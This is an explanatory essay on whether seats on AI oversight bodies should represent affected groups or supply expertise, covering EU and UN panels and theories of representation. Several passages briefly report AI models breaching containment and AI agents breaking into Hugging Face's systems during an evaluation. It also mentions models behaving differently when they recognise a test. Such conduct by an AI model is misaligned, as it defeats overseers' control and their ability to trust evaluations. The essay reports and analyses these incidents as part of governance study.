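# Should seats on AI oversight bodies represent affected groups or supply expertise?

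## What kinds of seat do AI oversight bodies have?

An AI oversight body is a board, panel, forum or commission that advises on, reviews or decides about the development or use of artificial intelligence. Governments, international organisations and companies have all set up such bodies. Some read the research and report on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. Some advise a regulator or a company, which can usually ignore the advice. A few can make binding decisions, such as ordering a firm to change a product.

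AI oversight bodies commonly have seats for people who speak for affected groups. An affected group consists of people whose interests or rights may change because of an AI system or a decision about it, such as job applicants whose CVs the system sorts or patients whose scans it reads. Other seats go to people who know the subject. A third kind, much rarer on official AI bodies, is filled by drawing names by lot.

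### Four features of a seat

For most purposes, a seat can be described by what qualifies its holder, who appoints them, whom they answer to, and what power the seat carries. Members of the same body can differ on all four.

A constituency seat is for someone who speaks for a defined group, such as workers, patients or small firms. The holder qualifies through a tie to that group, and the group's own organisation often nominates them. The seat is meant to make its holder answerable to the group, so a trade union official who argued against the union's position would have to justify that to the union.

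Expert seats go to people for their knowledge, and the appointing authority expects them to judge independently. They usually serve in a personal capacity, without instructions from a government, employer or other organisation. A German professor on an expert panel, for example, does not represent Germany or their university.

A lottery seat goes to a member of the public chosen at random, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education so that the group resembles the population. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen this way learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Holders of lottery seats do not represent an organisation and are not expected to have prior knowledge.

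A seat's label is the official description of what the seat is for, and it also determines which rules the holder must follow. It makes sense to forbid an expert who is judging a company's model from taking that company's advice on the verdict, but not to forbid a patients' delegate from consulting patients.

Accountability, the third of the four features, means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A panel member who publishes every opinion is only partly accountable if nobody can remove, reprimand or decline to reappoint them. The appointing authority often holds the power to impose consequences, and the group whose interests are at stake may have no say.

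Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is a body's right to advise or decide, and perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that the body has that right. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but normative legitimacy is a matter for argument. A body may have either one without the other.

### Two bodies under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives most of the work of supervising the largest AI models to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Member states coordinate through a separate AI Board. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed two more bodies to advise on enforcement, a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum of 174 members from civil society, academia and industry (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

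The Scientific Panel deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. It helps the AI Office develop evaluation methods, advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and supports national authorities that ask for help. Under *Article 68* of the law (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), members must have particular expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. They may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", and they must publish a declaration of interests.

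*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Members sit in their personal capacity for a renewable two-year term and cannot send a deputy. During that term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations must also cover close relatives.

These are expert seats, but the Commission must also consider nationality and gender when filling them. It must appoint at least one national of every EU member state and of each associated country in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), as long as there are suitable applicants, and never more than three from any of them. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one of the under-represented gender.

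The European Commission's published list of members follows these rules closely. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven, including France, Germany and Poland, have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, one short of the limit. Most of the 60 members work in academia. Nationality can therefore decide which of two good applicants gets a seat, although members may not act for their country once appointed.

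The scientific panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority must agree, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the complete alert. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, request changes to it, or close the alert without acting. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

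The panel can also ask for information that only a company holds. For such a request, the rapporteur, who is the member in charge of a task, needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may see any documents provided.

In both procedures, the experts can raise a matter with the AI Office, which decides what to do about it. The Commission also has less visible forms of control. After consulting the chair, it chooses which members work on which task. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who starts work on an alert unprompted does it unpaid. Members are therefore accountable to the Commission, mostly for their conduct. It may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence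 or confidentiality. The regulation does not allow dismissal for bad advice, although the Commission does decide who gets a second term.

In October, during its first half-year, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that at its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel began to scope its own work on evaluations, manipulation, loss of control, and cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The report mentions no qualified alert.

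The Advisory Forum's seats are harder to classify. The European Commission's online text of *Article 67* requires "a balanced selection of stakeholders, including industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society and academia" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). The membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial part, smaller and larger firms. These requirements fit seats that represent constituencies. But the next paragraph of the article limits the Commission's choice to stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI", and the Forum's first listed purpose is to provide technical expertise. A cleaners' union with many members in algorithmically managed jobs but no AI specialist might well be excluded. The article does not ban members from taking instructions, as the rules for the Scientific Panel do, so a member from a company or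 a charity is free to speak for it.

The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications. They serve two years, renewable once. Five institutions have permanent seats by law: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Article 67 requires a balance among groups, but it gives groups such as small firms no part in choosing or removing the members drawn from them.

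The Forum's powers are modest. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. It may write opinions, recommendations and other contributions at the request of the AI Board or the Commission, whereas the Scientific Panel can start an alert on its own initiative. The Commission has to consult the Forum, among other stakeholders, only when it prepares requests for technical standards under the Act and when it drafts common specifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). This consultation matters because companies will use such standards to show that their products comply with the law.

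Civil society groups complained about the delay in setting up the Forum. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later there were neither results nor a date for a first meeting. In April 2026 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) joined other organisations and researchers in an open letter to the head of the AI Office. ECNL's announcement of the letter, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), described the Forum as the only formal mechanism that brings civil society into the Act's implementation. ECNL also complained that the Commission had worked without the Forum's advice on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk AI systems, and on the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. The appointments came on 1 June, about nine months after applications closed. The Scientific Panel waited almost as long, from mid-September to the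 same day, so the delay does not show that the Commission favoured experts over stakeholders.

ECNL counted 36 representatives of registered non-profits among the 174 members of the EU AI Act Advisory Forum, and concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026).

ECNL's count of 36 may be too high, because it relies on non-profit registration, which trade associations often have too. But it may be too low as a count of non-commercial seats. The Act balances commercial and non-commercial interests, and academics presumably belong on the non-commercial side whether or not their university counts as a non-profit organisation. ECNL also has a member on the Forum, so it is hardly neutral. As an estimate of the share of seats representing people affected by AI systems, rather than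 people who build, sell or study them, a fifth is more likely too high than too low.

In July ECNL listed several open matters, including the co-chairs, the rules of procedure and the voting. The Forum, which first met online on 19 June, settled some of them at its second meeting on 16 November, when members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, represents the non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* gives no details of the voting rules and reports no first opinion. At that meeting the AI Office presented possible topics for advice, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. Two days later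 Lázaro Cabrera and the Scientific Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, briefed the member states, according to the Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

By late November, the Scientific Panel's experts had helped question two of the largest AI companies about actual incidents, while the Forum's stakeholders had elected their chairs. The difference in activity is partly because the incidents fell squarely within the Panel's remit, and partly because the Forum depends on someone asking it a question.

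### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, intending something closer to a world scientific committee. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), commits the panel to independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation. The panel's main job is an annual report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military, and it may add shorter briefs on topics of its choice. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, it sets no rules, enforces nothing and prescribes no policy, but its findings need no approval from the UN.

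More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's panel on artificial intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then submitted 40 names to the General Assembly. Expertise was the first criterion, followed by an interdisciplinary outlook, a balance of regions and genders, the inclusion of people from both developing and developed countries, and "due consideration" of governments' nominees.

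The 40 members are 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two share a nationality. They come from 37 countries, according to the list in IISD's report on the nominations. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has one, as does India. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipina journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

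In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Governments rarely vote on a list of scientists, but the United States insisted on it. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the United States also complained that the selection lacked transparency. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member Russia had nominated, who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, helps run a leading state-owned bank.

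The speeches after the vote, which the UN summarised the same day, are a good guide to what governments think a seat is for. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and others, told the members that their scientific excellence and independence were "essential to its legitimacy". China's delegate wanted the panel's work to reflect the experiences and needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development, and Iran's said that the voice of developing countries must be heard. These wishes are reasonable but hard to reconcile. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they have no mandate to voice a country's needs, and those from small or poor countries have no constituency to instruct them.

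The same disagreement had run through the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who took part in them for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. The developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke compares the outcome with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. That process takes six to seven years per cycle, but it commits governments to the findings. The AI panel reports every year and keeps governments out, which should help its scientific credibility. It is much less certain that governments will feel bound by conclusions they did not help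 to shape.

Almost everyone agreed on independence from industry. Even so, Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The UN asks members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The EU's Scientific Panel has nearly the same label but a stricter rule. It excludes AI providers' employees, so these four probably could not sit on it. Either rule can be defended, since the stricter one protects independence but much of the best knowledge about frontier AI is inside the companies.

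The panel has worked fast, releasing a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new intergovernmental forum, in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven areas, from the state of the science to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping that incident is no assurance that people will keep control of more capable systems.

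Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the first report's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio compares it with the earlier OECD and AI Act definitions and sees a drift away from human designers. Elsewhere in the report, the panel does name design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, so the criticism does not hold for the whole document. But it bears directly on how to fill the seats, because the forty people whom the UN picked for their expertise had to choose a definition that affects whom policymakers will blame when things go wrong, and technical knowledge alone cannot settle that choice.

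The three bodies compare as follows.

| | EU Scientific Panel | EU Advisory Forum | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies the holder | Expertise in AI and independence from AI providers, within limits on nationality and a gender preference | A place in a stakeholder category, plus "recognised expertise" in AI | Expertise, with a balance of regions, genders and levels of development |
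| Who appoints | The Commission | The Commission; five institutions sit by law | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| To whom the holder answers | Personal capacity, no instructions; the Commission can dismiss for breaches of independence or confidentiality | No ban on instructions, so in practice often the holder's own organisation | Personal capacity; must disclose interests |
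| What power the seat carries | A share in formal alerts and information requests, on which the AI Office decides | Advice at the request of the Commission or AI Board; consultation on standards | Annual reports and briefs, with no regulatory power |

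## What does it mean for a seat-holder to represent a group?

A charity's member on the EU's Advisory Forum may speak for the charity, but it is harder to say whether that person also represents the people the charity tries to help. Most of the relevant theory concerns parliaments, where voters choose the members and can remove them. AI oversight bodies rarely elect their members, so the answer depends largely on how far representation is possible without elections.

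Suppose a government sets up a body to review hiring software, which ranks CVs, times online tests and scores recorded interviews. One seat is for disabled jobseekers. The first holder is an engineer who uses a wheelchair and works for a software company. The second is a blind man whom the members of a national disability organisation elected as their delegate. The third is a lawyer who is not disabled but has spent fifteen years suing employers whose software rejected disabled applicants. All three would probably say they represent disabled jobseekers, but each would mean something different.

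### Pitkin's senses of representation

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several uses of the word "representation" that people tend to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four, each with its own standard for assessing representatives.

Formalistic representation consists of two institutional arrangements, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process by which representatives get the right to act for others, and accountability means that they must answer to those people. Neither provides a standard for how well representatives do the job, so a properly elected delegate may still do it badly.

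A descriptive representative resembles the group and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. Symbolic representation depends on whether the group accepts the person as standing for it. A substantive representative acts for the group and is judged by whether the policies they push for serve its interests. Pitkin favoured substantive representation, but in *Political Representation*, an article in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, Pitkin requires representatives to be responsive to people's wishes as well as to act in their interest, so they should be neither independent experts nor commissioners who merely carry out orders.

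The senses lead to different rules for the seat. Authorisation requires that disabled jobseekers choose the holder, and accountability requires that they can also remove the holder. Descriptive representation requires the government to look into candidates' own lives, while symbolic representation requires someone to ask disabled jobseekers whether they accept the person. No appointment rule can guarantee substantive representation, because it can be judged only once the holder has started work.

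| | Engineer | Organisation's delegate | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | From the government only | From the organisation's members, then from the government | From the government; her clients authorised her only to argue their own cases |
| Accountability | To the government | To the members, who can elect someone else | To the government, and loosely to future clients |
| Descriptive | Partial: disabled, but in work | Partial: disabled, but in an established post | None |
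| Symbolic | Only if disabled jobseekers accept her | Some evidence of acceptance, from members | Possible, if her cases have won their trust |
| Substantive | Depends on her conduct | Depends on his conduct | Depends on her conduct, though her record is a good sign |

None of the three passes every test. The delegate does best on the formal tests, but jobseekers who never joined the organisation could not vote for him. The lawyer fails the descriptive test completely, but many disabled jobseekers might choose her if asked.

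### Delegates and trustees

Even a properly elected representative has to decide whose judgement to follow. Under the delegate model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with James Madison, representatives follow the preferences their constituents have expressed. Under the trustee model, they follow their own view of the best course. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician usually cited for this model, told the voters of Bristol that Parliament was not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", and that a member, once chosen, belonged to the assembly of the whole nation.

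Suppose the disability organisation votes to demand a ban on software that scores recorded interviews. The review body then receives test results suggesting that, under a ban, employers would go back to informal interviews, in which managers reject even more disabled applicants. On the delegate model, the blind man must vote for the ban or ask his members for new instructions. On the trustee model, he should vote against the ban if the results convince him, and explain his vote afterwards. His title of delegate does not settle which model he should follow.

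Pitkin's advice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was to live with the contradiction and protect the autonomy of both the representative and the represented. This has practical consequences for a seat. A rule against taking instructions, like the one for the EU's Scientific Panel, rules out the delegate model, and a strict confidentiality rule nearly does. If the blind man may not tell his members what the tests found, they cannot give him sensible new instructions, and he has to act as a trustee even if nobody intended that.

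### When shared experience matters

Many theorists have dismissed descriptive representation on the grounds that resembling people does not guarantee doing anything for them. Some evidence supports them. Irene Diamond found in the 1970s that most women in the New Hampshire legislature did not see themselves as acting for women, and Carol Swain concluded in 1993 that having more Black members of the US Congress would not necessarily improve the representation of Black Americans' tangible interests.

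The American political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) accepts these findings in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* but still answers the title's question with "a contingent yes". She argues that descriptive representation has drawbacks, but that its benefits outweigh them in four situations.

One is mistrust. Where one group has long dominated another, people in the weaker group may speak more freely to somebody who has been through the same things. Claudine Gay's data from 1996 showed that Black Americans were more likely to contact their member of Congress if that member was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the analysis for women and found no such difference, so the effect depends on the group. Neither study covers disabled people, though an applicant who hides a condition from employers might plausibly tell the engineer about it before telling a stranger.

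Another is when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is so new that nobody has worked out positions on it. Mansbridge's example is from 1993, when Senator Jesse Helms proposed an amendment renewing a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and defeated it by persuading colleagues to reverse their votes. Her campaign had presumably never mentioned the subject, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. Hiring software raises many such issues, which no party manifesto or organisation's policy paper has yet covered.

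Mansbridge's other two situations have less to do with the quality of decisions. If a group was once thought unfit to rule, seeing its members in office changes what others think the group is capable of. If a group regards the political system as illegitimate, having its own members in office may make it feel included. People with disabilities have a fair claim to representation on the first ground, since many countries have denied the vote to people under guardianship.

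The British theorist Anne Phillips made a related case in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that it matters who voices political ideas. Parties offer ideas in packages, she argued, and concerns that fit no package get left out. People also tend to argue harder for their own concerns than for other people's. Newcomers can widen the range of options, which Mansbridge considers especially important while an issue is still taking shape.

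The lawyer is an awkward case for this argument because she has shown plenty of vigour in fifteen years of lawsuits. She might fall short on the options, though. A litigator works with claims the law already recognises, so she may ask for extra time in the online test for anyone who can prove a disability. The engineer, who has sat such tests, may ask why the test has a time limit at all. The lawyer could think of that too, and the engineer could miss it, but the case for presence is that the engineer is more likely to raise it.

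### Groups are not uniform

An old objection to descriptive seats is that no principle limits which groups should get one. James Morone and Theodore Marmor raised it in 1981 against an American law that required the consumers on the boards of more than 200 local health agencies to be broadly representative of the local population. They asked whether this requirement meant seats for left-handers, redheads and Lithuanians.

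Mansbridge argues that a group's claim to representation depends on the decision. For example, left-handers' perspectives belong in a discussion about the design of surgical instruments, and their interests should be represented in any vote where those interests conflict with other people's. By the same reasoning, disabled jobseekers have a strong claim to a seat on a body that reviews timed tests and interview scoring, and a much weaker claim to one on a panel that reviews something such as weather models.

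The harder problem is that members of a group differ from one another. Using a wheelchair gives the engineer no insight into how speech recognition handles a stammer, or how a blind applicant gets through a form that a screen reader cannot read. Seating her as the voice of disabled people implies that they share some essence, and it encourages the body to stop asking other disabled people. Mansbridge regards this "essentialism" as the greatest drawback of descriptive representation. She proposes choosing groups because of their history and circumstances, and having more than one representative from each.

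Mansbridge argues that although one person can in theory bring a perspective into a discussion, in practice several people will think of more, find it easier to voice an unpopular view, be able to spread out across subcommittees, and show the group's variety by disagreeing among themselves. She also prefers flexible arrangements to permanent quotas, which lock in a particular idea of the group. Mansbridge (2023) adds that the best descriptive representative varies with the context. For the hiring body, this would mean two or three seats, perhaps for people with different impairments and including somebody who is out of work, and a review of the list each term. That is a large share of a body of fifteen. One seat is better than none, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the body has heard from disabled people.

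Resemblance can also weaken accountability, because people scrutinize a representative less when that person is one of their own. A Black member of Congress told Swain that because Black voters were loyal, his performance got little scrutiny. Mansbridge's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, partly answers this worry. She contrasts a "sanctions model", where people monitor their representative and punish failure, with a "selection model", where they choose someone who already shares their aims and then expect explanations from them. An oversight body with no elections has to rely on selection. But selection only works if the people choosing share the group's aims, and in the example a government official chose the engineer.

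### One person and millions of people

To explain how one person can represent a large group, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished three things a representative might represent in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000): interests, opinions and perspectives. Interests are what people stand to gain or lose. Opinions are their beliefs and values about what should be done. A perspective is the set of experiences, questions and concerns that comes with a position in society.

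Mark Brown's *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* (2006) builds on this distinction. Brown explains that a perspective, unlike an interest or an opinion, has no fixed content. People who share one tend to ask the same questions but may give different answers. For example, jobseekers who stammer will all want to know how the software treats silence, but one may want recorded interviews banned while another would rather record an answer at home, in several takes, than face a panel of strangers.

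One person can plausibly contribute a group's perspective, and the group's members can accept a looser resemblance to themselves than they would if that person were bargaining for them. But one person cannot report the opinions of millions or weigh their interests against everybody else's. Whether a perspective also counts as a kind of expertise is a separate question.

The number of seats a group needs therefore depends on the body's purpose. Mansbridge separates a representative body's deliberative function, working out what would be good and for whom, from its aggregative function, settling real conflicts of interest by counting votes. Deliberation requires every relevant perspective to be present, while fair aggregation requires each interest to have votes in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A single seat for disabled jobseekers is defensible on a body that deliberates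 to reach an opinion. If the body votes on how many wrongful rejections employers may accept in return for cheaper recruitment, one vote in fifteen may be far too few, even if that seat ensures the group's perspective is heard.

### Representation as a claim

The delegate and trustee models both assume that a group has interests that a representative can know in advance and then follow or interpret. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), the political theorist Michael Saward rejects that assumption. He treats representation as a claim that somebody makes about a group, which others may accept, dispute or ignore. He thinks winning an election is one good way to back up such a claim, but not the only one.

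Saward's *Representation* (2006), a book chapter on environmental politics, breaks a claim to represent into five parts. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is an idea of some real thing, the referent. In the hiring case, the disability organisation is the maker and the blind delegate is the subject. The referent is the actual population of disabled jobseekers, and the object is an idea of them, perhaps as capable people whom crude software shuts out of work. The audience includes the government, the press and, ideally, the jobseekers themselves.

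The gap between the object and the referent causes problems for advocacy organisations, because their picture of the people they speak for is always selective. It may leave out people who like the software, do not call themselves disabled, or care more about benefits than about recruitment. An organisation's staff, donors and active members may also have priorities that jobseekers do not share. Saward accepts that speaking for people can silence them, and that well-connected minorities can use representative claims as weapons.

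Saward replies that the audience can answer back, or "read back" the claim, by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim also gives people an identity from which to object, since nobody can complain about being misrepresented as a disabled jobseeker until somebody claims to represent disabled jobseekers. Writing for openDemocracy, Saward recommends healthy scepticism towards all such claims and asks whether the people concerned have a chance to make counter-claims.

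This describes well how the lawyer could become a representative. She has no mandate and no disability, but if disabled jobseekers hear her claim and endorse it, she has a basis for representing them that the engineer may lack. It works less well as a standard, because a government might accept her claim without the jobseekers ever hearing it, and the seat would still appear to represent them. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) raises a similar worry, that attention to how claims are performed may push aside the question of whether representatives respond to the people they represent. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for a group from portraying it as being a certain way, a difference that the language of claims blurs. The organisation does both. Its members can check how their delegate acts for them by reading the delegate's votes, but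 only the wider population of disabled jobseekers can say whether the portrayal is accurate.

### Who belongs to the affected group?

So far the example has assumed that disabled jobseekers are the group that deserves the seat. The usual argument for this is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence on it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, calls this a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Modern versions often follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion available. But he immediately saw a problem with it, because a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his own people should vote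 in American elections.

A rival principle would include only those whom a rule binds. The hiring example shows that this is too narrow, because the body's rules would bind software vendors and employers, and on a strict reading jobseekers would have no claim to be included. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, makes the same point with a national fishing quota, which binds only that country's fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest that the narrower principle works best as part of the wider one.

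But Goodin also argued that the wider principle is incoherent if taken strictly. In the strict version, only people whom a decision actually affects may take part in it, and who they are depends on what is decided. If the hiring body orders longer tests, it affects people who read slowly. If it bans interview scoring, it affects people with unusual speech or facial movements. The body would therefore have to make the decision before it could know who may take part in making it. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the strict version.

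Goodin's alternative is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But who might be affected depends on the agenda, which raises the question of who sets it. Applied fully, the principle would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepted that this was impossible in practice and suggested that international law might instead compensate people for harm from decisions in which they had no say.

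In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that territorial electorates made sense because neighbours had more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another than with strangers. Location was only a proxy for those dealings, and it has become a poor one.

Affected groups are harder to identify when an AI system has very many users. A vendor may sell the same hiring software in dozens of countries and change it for all of them with one update. The people with the most at stake are often not its users, since the employer uses the software and the applicant may not know it exists. General-purpose models make the problem harder still, because people use them in ways that nobody listed when the oversight body was set up. For example, a chatbot built for office work may be used to sort CVs.

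Software can also create unnamed groups. A scoring system that marks down long pauses would disadvantage people who stammer, people speaking a second language and people with bad internet connections. They share an interest, but they have no common organisation, and most would never find out about one another. A constituency seat normally assumes a group that can nominate somebody. Here, somebody would have to claim to represent the group before it could nominate anyone, much as Saward describes.

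Supporters of the principle have ways to moderate it. Fung and Gray describe versions that give people influence in proportion to their stake, and Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, consider weighting votes by stake. People can also have influence without a vote, through a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to examine the effects on people who are absent. Fung and Gray write that, at its most modest, the principle can act as a tripwire, warning that a decision is hurting people who have no means of influencing it.

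This modest version suits oversight bodies best. It cannot produce a membership list or show how many seats a group should have, but it can show who is missing. Employers can already influence the vendor by taking their business elsewhere. Disabled jobseekers carry much of the risk but are not customers, so they lack that influence. That is a good reason to give them a seat, even though nobody could say exactly how many of them there are or where they live.

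### People chosen by lot

The government might avoid all this by drawing the holder's name at random. Brown examines that possibility for four kinds of citizen panel that work much like a citizens' assembly and last a few days: citizens' juries, consensus conferences, planning cells and deliberative polls. He breaks democratic representation into five elements (authorisation, accountability, participation, expertise and resemblance) and checks the panels against each.

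Randomly selected panels do worst on the formal elements of representation, authorization and accountability. Brown notes that people might agree to have those who govern them chosen by lot, but that the draw itself is not an act of consent. Random selection gives panel members what he calls lay authority, which entitles them to contribute their experience and insight but not to act on anyone's behalf. The public cannot hold them to account, since it did not choose them and cannot remove them. They do have to give one another reasons, which is a weaker kind of accountability.

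Lotteries also limit participation. Brown points out that a lottery gives everyone an equal probability of selection, but people who are not selected cannot take part, however much they care. He therefore rejects the claim, often made by enthusiasts, that a lottery gives everyone an equal opportunity to take part.

Panels do better on expertise, even though their members are laypeople. A representative who acts as a trustee is supposed to form an informed judgement of the public interest, and panel members who have questioned specialists and owe nothing to a party or lobby are well placed to do that.

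Panels' other strength is that they resemble the public, provided that their members represent perspectives. A member does not become the agent of everyone of the same age or sex. Brown therefore prefers a cross-section, with at least one person from every relevant group, to a strict statistical sample. The difference is large for small groups. If one adult in fifty were a disabled jobseeker, a purely random panel of twenty would have about a two-in-three chance of including none. Reserving a place would over-represent disabled jobseekers, but Brown thinks the richer discussion outweighs the unfairness.

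A disabled jobseeker chosen in this way could tell the hiring body what the software was like to use and join the other members in judging what would be best for everyone. But she would not be a delegate of other disabled jobseekers, so she could not commit them to a compromise, and they could not replace her if she agreed to a bad one.

Brown's sharpest criticism is of a stronger claim for random selection, made by James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll. Fishkin presents the poll's results as what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. Brown objects that if this were so, the public would have little reason to deliberate. He argues that people can leave technical questions to specialists without losing their moral independence, but cannot hand over their moral judgement to a panel. He wants panels to offer their conclusions as advice and as one contribution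 to a continuing public debate.

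## What counts as expertise, and when do affected people have it?

A disabled jobseeker on the body that reviews hiring software can contribute a perspective, but she may also know things that the specialists do not. If she does, there is a reason to give her a seat beyond whom she represents, because without her the body would get some answers wrong.

### Work that only specialists can do

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed a test of whether it could help someone break into a power company's network. The result is reassuring only if the testers ran the test well. Somebody on the oversight body has to ask whether they gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, how many attempts they allowed, whether the tasks had leaked into the training data, and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. A member who cannot judge the answers has to take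 the developer's word.

Classifying models and tracing failures also take skill. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and anyone who has the figure can apply that rule. But the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and then somebody has to judge whether a smaller model is as capable as the big ones. When a system fails, tracing the cause may mean reading logs, rerunning the model under changed conditions and ruling out components one by one.

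*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses two crash tests to show how spectators can misjudge a demonstration. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this never would be. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the flask's wagon, which might have dug in and worsened the impact. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying 75 dummies to test a fuel that was supposed to prevent fires. The plane burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. But the crash was harsher than planned, a steel pylon had gone into an engine, and some passengers could have escaped. People watching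 a company demonstrate that its AI model is safe could easily make the same mistakes.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, adds two arguments for expert leadership: AI develops faster than democratic procedures can respond, and exaggerated fears and hopes distort public discussion. The argument from speed is good when a body must react within weeks, as the AI Office must when it receives an alert from the EU's Scientific Panel. It is weaker for general rules that will stand for years. It also counts against some experts, since a professor who last trained a large model in 2021 may know less about current ones than a junior engineer.

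### Doing the work and discussing it

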